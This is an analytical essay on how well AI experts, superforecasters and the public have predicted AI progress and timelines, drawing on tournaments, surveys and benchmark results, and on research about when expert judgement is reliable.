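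This null result is more informative than the 2012 one. With groups of 80 and 89, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.43 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/80 + 1/89)), so a large gap between superforecasters and experts as a whole would probably have shown up. But the debates may have brought the groups closer together, since each side heard the other's reasons.

The result is less clear for AI experts, because the institute's summary does not give the number of experts who worked on AI. If the experts were divided evenly among the four main subjects, only about 20 did. A comparison of 20 AI experts with about 80 superforecasters could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. AI experts could therefore have been noticeably better or worse than superforecasters without the tournament reliably showing it.

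The gap between the participants and the public was much larger. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Armstrong told his audience in 2012 that their guess was probably as good as an expert's, but that probably wasn't true for these questions. Some of the gap may exist because the participants spent months on their forecasts and had teammates to correct them. The questions were also short-term and covered several subjects, so the result doesn't show that experts are better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

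### Four surprises about AI

Four of the tournament's questions concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The remaining question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

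| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised by each result. The ratios measure how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then be 98% confident in the experts. But the results are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models raised all the scores. If the four benchmarks together provide only as much evidence as one typical result, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, and the same person should be about 74% confident.

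The experts' lead could also reflect optimism about technology in general. They also expected more progress on climate technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate as a result. The median expert predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who expect fast progress will look skilful in a field that happens to be moving fast, although the climate and AI experts were presumably different people, so these results don't prove that the AI experts were merely lucky.

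Earlier contests had the opposite result. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on difficult benchmarks, and he ran a follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress both times, and that experts underestimated it even more. So within a few years, experts have done both better and worse than skilled forecasters on much the same kind of question.

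Individual forecasters in both groups of the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. These algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Armstrong and Sotala had noted in 2012 that simple models often do better when experts perform badly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

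This lesson is hard to apply to human-level AI. A forecaster can extend a line through past benchmark scores, but someone still has to judge what score would count as human-level AI and whether any benchmark measures it.

### The panel's forecasts so far

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked experts and the public about more recent benchmarks, and AI has already passed several of the figures they gave:

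| Measure | Forecast for | Median expert | Median member of the public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | End of 2026 | 14% | – | 53% by end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | End of 2030 | 33% | – | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon (80% success) | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

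The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench results come from Todd, who in October 2026 compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. On FrontierMath, the experts' median forecast was 19 points too low and the public's 44, with four years still to go.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, which the median expert had not expected until five years later. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem therefore adds almost seven points, and the rise from 14% to 33% amounts to about three problems. The forecast was still much too low, but a benchmark this small can make progress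 look more sudden than it is.

On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon (its measure of task length) of 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Todd, who predicted six hours, thought in October that this was on track. If six hours proves right, the groups' errors will be nearly the same because their forecasts were, with the experts off by 2.6 hours, the superforecasters by 2.5 and the public by 3.

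In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind actual progress, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true within six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

This ranking deserves some caution. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so some of the scored forecasts are Todd's own, and Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd is candid about personal misses, including a forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, when it reached 40% a year earlier. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and didn't calculate an average score for each group.

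Checking 2030 forecasts in 2026 also introduces a bias, because it can find only underestimates. A forecast of 75% is proved too low as soon as AI scores 76%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030. In 2012 the bias ran the other way, because only people who had expected AI too soon could be proved wrong.

A fairer test uses questions that all come due on the same day. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one such test, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. These are some of the results:

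| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
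| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Their record was more mixed than the panel's, although they still underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it.

The forecasters are hard to classify as experts or non-experts. Most had found the survey through posts on X or an AI newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Most would count as experts under the 2012 paper's rule of "some degree of expertise", but hardly any would under a rule based on citations. Yet their median for FrontierMath was almost perfect, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most, was well below the true trend several months later.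 Enthusiasts may simply do well in years of fast progress, as the tournament's experts did on AI.

### A famous problem in mathematics

AI researchers' predictions missed by the most. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. One of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

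Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years but waited less than two.

Formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, but the forecast looks poor whatever the outcome. Even if a correct solution took another ten years, the median forecast would still be 18 years too late.

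In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used another of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to explain why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They distinguished between "grind", steady work that people can predict fairly well, and insight, which they can't. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was their example of a problem that needs insight. They wrote that its age hinted that a solution probably wasn't close, and that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. The researchers surveyed in 2024 did try, and the result supports Armstrong and Sotala's pessimism about such predictions.

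The survey covered only researchers, so it can't show whether outsiders would have done better. The panel's question about the same prize problems allows that comparison, because experts, superforecasters and the public all answered it. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, they gave the chance that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers. In this case all three groups were predicting the same event over the same period, so their forecasts proved about equally accurate when the solution came about a year later.

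The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 are close to an extrapolation from the historical record alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. At a constant rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Several panellists with low forecasts cited this record. Extrapolating from the past worked well for slow-moving quantities in the tournament, but it failed here because AI changed the rate.

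Some low forecasts also reflected the prize's rules. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of these panellists thought this made a result by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. So they may have expected a proof sooner than their forecasts suggest.

Individual experts disagreed with each other far more than experts as a group disagreed with the public. The top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Many of the optimists cited a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, while the sceptics thought that current AI lacked the necessary creativity. For this question, knowing which expert to believe would have helped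 far more than knowing whether to believe experts or the public.

### Short-term accuracy and AI timelines

People who predict next year's AI well don't so far seem to have a distinctive view about human-level AI, which makes all these scores less useful. Epoch AI divided its forecasters by whether they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those who did gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it to take longer, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

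This makes sense if people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Two forecasters can both expect AI to solve nearly every problem on a test, while one thinks human-level AI will follow soon and the other thinks the test leaves out most of what workers do. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, and scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle that question.

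Similarly, in the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks, including those from AI.

One of the tournament's remaining questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is much closer to a timeline prediction. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the squared errors will be 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0081 and 0.0001. The superforecasters will then have the lower error, but by too little to show that they understood the question better.

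## Deciding how far to defer to experts

Deferring to experts means moving one's estimate towards theirs because of who they are, without judging their argument. Armstrong and Sotala saw the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions as a reason not to defer. They thought it suggested that both groups reason in the same way, "negating the point of expertise".

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

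1. Experts and outsiders predict similar dates.
2. If experts knew something useful about when human-level AI will arrive, their dates would differ from outsiders' dates.
3. So experts know nothing useful, and outsiders have no reason to defer to them.

The misread column and the small sample undermine the first step. The other two would be doubtful even with perfect data.

### What likeness can and can't show

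The second step fails if outsiders get their dates from experts, as AI Impacts points out. It also fails if knowledge changes how confident people are in their date but not the date itself. A researcher who has good reasons to rule out both 2015 and 2200 might settle on the same year as a journalist who guessed.

Perhaps neither group knows anything, which would also make them look alike. But even then it doesn't follow that an outsider should ignore experts. Suppose an outsider and an expert are equally bad at this, each typically wrong by 20 years, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their two dates will typically be wrong by only about 14 years (20/√2), so the outsider should move halfway towards the expert. More generally, the best weight to put on the expert's date is:

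weight on expert = (outsider's error)² / ((outsider's error)² + (expert's error)²)

If the expert's typical error were 40 years, twice the outsider's, the expert's date should still get a weight of 20% when the two dates are averaged. Averaging helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Equal skill removes any reason to prefer the expert's date to a journalist's, but it doesn't mean that experts add nothing.

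Armstrong and Sotala also argued from disagreement among experts. We listen to experts because their skills and experience should lead them to correct insights. If other experts with the same background reach the opposite conclusion, they argued, the insight can't have come from the background, so we should discount it. This seems too strong, because two experts can disagree and both be closer to the truth than a layman. AI Impacts accepts that a spread of about a century means many individual predictions are badly wrong, but thinks the predictions may still be informative when combined. If ten experts each miss by 30 years in unrelated directions, their average will typically miss by nine or ten. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all ten share, so a shared bias towards early dates would be more worrying than the scatter.

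### How far a null result should change one's mind

Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that experts know something useful about timelines, and then hears that a study found experts and outsiders alike. How much confidence they should lose depends on how often the study would have found this anyway. Say it is a weak study, which would find the groups alike 75% of the time if experts do know something and 95% of the time if they don't. Bayes' theorem then gives a new confidence of:

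(0.70 × 0.75) / (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.525 / 0.81 ≈ 65%

A strong study would find the groups alike only 20% of the time if experts know something. If it does find them alike, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.14 / 0.425, or about 33%, that experts know something. That is a large drop from the starting 70%, whereas the same finding from the weak study barely changes the probability.

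The 2012 comparison was about as powerful as the weak study, if we assume that real knowledge would produce a gap of about 13 percentage points in the share of each group naming a given ten-year period. A strong study of the same gap would need a little over 200 people in each group. Two complications make a null result count for even less:

| Study | Finds "alike" if experts know something | Finds "alike" if they don't | Confidence afterwards |
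|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Strong, but outsiders may have copied experts | 57.5% | 95% | 59% |
| Weak | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Weak, with some people in the wrong group | 84% | 95% | 67% |

The second row assumes an even chance that the experts' knowledge has spread so widely that there is no gap left between experts and non-experts. A large sample can't fix this problem, so a survey would have to ask people where they got their predicted dates. The last row uses the labelling errors that Grace noticed, which would shrink a 13-point gap to about 10. It is probably the closest of the four rows to what the 2012 paper did, and in it someone who starts at 70% belief shifts by three points.

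The starting figure matters much more than the study. Someone who began at 30% would fall to 25% after the weak study, so two people who disagreed about experts beforehand would disagree nearly as much afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala began with a low opinion of expert timeline predictions for theoretical reasons, and those reasons are still most of the case for their scepticism.

### Optimists in the field

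Even a large gap between experts' and outsiders' predictions wouldn't have shown that experts know more. AI Impacts suggests thinking of a person's timeline as depending partly on knowledge about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly. So experts would give earlier dates than a random group of people who had learned just as much.

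Selection can create a gap between experts and non-experts even when neither group knows more than the other. Imagine nine students who know equally little and guess that AI will arrive in 2030, 2040, 2050 and so on up to 2110. The three with the earliest dates become AI researchers and the other six do something else. The researchers' average is 2040 and everyone else's is 2085, a gap of 45 years. The average of all nine guesses is 2070, so selection has moved the researchers' average 30 years earlier and the others' only 15 years later. The smaller group's average moves further, which is why AI Impacts expects most of the bias to be among the researchers.

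AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups in the edited dataset as a rough upper limit on the bias: up to about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and "others". The bias also affects any overall summary, because most surveys have sampled the more optimistic groups. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers.

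People with early dates may also be more likely to mention them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will put it in their books, and the other five will leave it out. Someone who collected predictions from the books would find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten people is 2050.

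Selection can't explain everything. If it were the main influence, AI researchers should give earlier dates than the public, but in Walsh's 2017 poll theirs were more than twenty years later. Perhaps learning about AI had made them more cautious, or perhaps Walsh's non-experts were unusually excited. Selection more convincingly explains the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, since few people would choose to work on general AI if they thought it was a century away. But AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to rule out as a cause there too. And a group selected for optimism can still be right, as AI's recent record on benchmarks shows.

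The best way to separate the two explanations would be to follow the same people over time. Researchers could ask students for their AI timeline predictions before they choose a field and again ten years later. Differences in the first answers would come from selection, while knowledge could only affect how the answers changed. The researchers would also need a comparison group, because everyone's predictions shift when AI improves.

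### When experts do well

The better argument for doubting timeline predictions comes from psychology and doesn't depend on the 2012 data. By the early 1990s, some psychologists thought experts were impressive and others thought they were hopeless. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in more static fields, such as physics.

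Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges, insurance analysts and others. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly despite long experience. The successful professions tended to have predictable, repeated tasks and good feedback about mistakes.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later reached a similar view. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who use it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they wrote that they had expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has a dangerous infection before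 a blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. A trader is unlikely to develop similar skill at picking stocks, since any reliable public sign that a stock will rise should already be reflected in its price.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another, which they called "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at noticing fraud. AI researchers could easily have the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2,778 researchers they surveyed in 2023 as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

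The table applies some of the conditions to two kinds of forecast:

| Condition | When human-level AI will arrive | Next year's score on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None until it arrives | Within a year |
| Repetition | It arrives for the first time only once | New models and tests appear every few months |
| Breaking the task into parts | Possible, but nobody has a full list of the parts | Fairly easy, as the problems and past scores are known |
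| Simple aids, such as trend lines | Need an agreed finishing point, which doesn't exist | Apply directly |

Armstrong and Sotala compared timeline prediction with a longer list of conditions that affect expert judgement, based on Shanteau's, and found only one clearly favourable condition, that everyone expects some errors. They added that experts can improve their chances by breaking the problem up, building models, or practising on related questions that do give feedback. Some predictors had done this, but a surprisingly large number had not.

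Benchmark forecasts show how feedback can help people correct their mistakes. Epoch AI looked at forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that some people had predicted average RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score the test allows. Others predicted Cybench scores that were too low because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Both groups could discover their mistake within a year and avoid it next time, but a person who makes the same kind of mistake about human-level AI may never find out.

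Even a year is a long wait for feedback by the standards of research on expertise. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise develops from immediate, accurate feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that becoming a chess master takes about 10,000 hours of practice, while someone who forecasts five benchmarks a year gets 50 results in a decade.

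Some evidence suggests that AI researchers' dates don't come from a stable skill. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others how likely this was within a fixed number of years. Answers to the first question put the 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The researchers also gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Some respondents may have seen a real distinction, but the 69-year difference is larger than the gap between experts and the public in any of the surveys.

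The most famous evidence against expert forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied long-term predictions of political and economic events. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, fifteen years of results showed that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blamed the difficulty of the task rather than the experts. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different in ways nobody could have predicted.

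It isn't obvious that AI is that unpredictable. Technology has some long, steady trends, and AI Impacts notes that experts can predict plenty of things, including chemical reactions, astronomical events and the existence of the Higgs boson. AI Impacts had not investigated how predictable AI is by comparison, or how bad "poor" expert predictions usually are.

None of this makes outsiders' predictions any more reliable. Outsiders face the same lack of feedback, and Tetlock's newspaper readers only matched the experts. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that every problem with expert opinion applies equally to non-experts, whom we have no reason to trust in the first place. The psychological research makes it plausible that experts and outsiders are about equally bad at predicting timelines, which is what Armstrong and Sotala thought their data showed.

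The research is also mainly about intuition, and an expert can instead follow an explicit rule. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because people apply their own rules inconsistently. An AI researcher who writes down a rule for predicting a date from today's systems, and sticks to it, might therefore do better than by relying on intuition, and other people can check the rule.

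### Five policies

The simplest policy is to find the experts and use their median date. Hardly anyone in this debate defends it without qualification. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' familiarity with the technology equips them to make educated guesses, but call the researchers' predictions one piece of the puzzle and not a reliable guide. Grace was at least as cautious in an earlier interview, where she recommended treating experts' dates as only weak evidence (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*). Following the experts also requires deciding who they are, and that choice alone can move the date by a decade or more.

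Another option is to give every group some weight. 80,000 Hours did this in early 2025 with company leaders, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting site Metaculus and two sets of superforecasters. Their dates for a 25% chance of AGI ranged from 2026 for the company leaders to about 2047 for one set of superforecasters. 80,000 Hours concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, though many experts expected it to take much longer. If every group gets equal weight, the result depends on how the forecasters are grouped. For example, splitting superforecasters into two groups gives them twice the weight of any other group.

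Weighting people by their record, as Armstrong and Sotala suggested, avoids that problem, but it works only if people who are right about small things also tend to be right about large ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks, though those views were about catastrophes by 2100, not dates for AI. If the same is true of timelines, giving more weight to accurate forecasters will hardly change the answer, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of views. The tournament's 2030 questions will provide a better test, because those forecasts were made about eight years ahead.

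Readers can also judge a prediction by its argument and ignore who made it. Armstrong and Sotala advised this for non-experts' predictions, ideally without knowing the author. Failing that, they suggested asking whether the prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They also advised looking for hidden assumptions. For example, many people have predicted that AI will arrive when computers match some measure of the brain, such as its operations per second. They assume, often without argument, that AI needs no new insights. 80,000 Hours prefers to work through the evidence directly instead of relying on groups of experts.

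Judging arguments is probably the best policy for people who can do it well, but doing it well is hard without expertise. Experts often know which plausible assumptions are false, while a layman can follow every step of an argument without noticing what is missing.

A reader of Armstrong's first results in August 2012 made a similar objection to any distrust of experts, arguing that people who distrust them usually end up trusting their own guess, or whatever argument they have just thought of, which nobody has tested either. That does seem to be what people do. The reader thought they should instead widen their range in every direction, which Armstrong and Sotala's paper also recommends.

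Trusting the experts less should widen a forecast in both directions, rather than only push it later. Suppose someone in 2026 accepts a median date of 2050 for AI and is 80% sure that the 24-year wait is right to within a factor of two, which gives a range of 2038 to 2074. They then decide the experts are less reliable and widen the factor to four, which gives a range of 2032 to 2122. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of AI by 2036 rises from about 5% to 21%, and the chance of AI arriving after 2086 rises from about 5% to 20%.

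A very wide range gives little help with planning, but it can still be enough to act on. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A sensible passenger would treat the risk as serious without waiting for the experts to agree.

### The policies applied to one forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 median forecasts for eight-hour software tasks, which make a convenient test case, were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

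| Policy | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Follow the experts | 2030 |
| Weight all three groups equally | Late 2031 |
| Weight by record | 2029 |
| Judge the argument | 2027 |
| Widen the experts' range | 2030, with a range of 2027 to 2042 |

The equal-weight date is an average, and the public's late answer makes it later. The middle of the three medians is 2030, so the method of combining the groups matters here about as much as the weights.

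One could weight the groups by their track record in the whole 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and the public was far behind. Counting experts and superforecasters equally and leaving out the public gives 2029. Or one could use only the tournament's four AI benchmarks, where experts on average gave about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did. Weighting experts and superforecasters five to two still gives 2029, because their dates were already so close.

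The argument is a simple extrapolation from May 2026, when the best model managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. At the doubling time implied by the panel's own short-term forecasts, models would reach eight hours in about March 2027. At half that pace, they would get there in early 2028. The public's date would be right only if each doubling took about eight years. Readers can see that this requires a drastic slowdown without knowing who gave the answer, and anyone who expects such a slowdown should be able to explain why.

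The widened range uses the factor of four from before, so a four-year wait becomes one to 16 years. It is the only entry in the table that includes both the extrapolation and the public's date.

Judging the argument works well here because the measure is clear and the target is less than two doublings away. For AGI, people can't agree on what to extrapolate or how far to extrapolate it, so there is more reason to rely on other people's judgment. But the choice of whom to follow may not matter much. Switching from the panel's experts to its superforecasters moves the median date by only three years. The experts' forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years.
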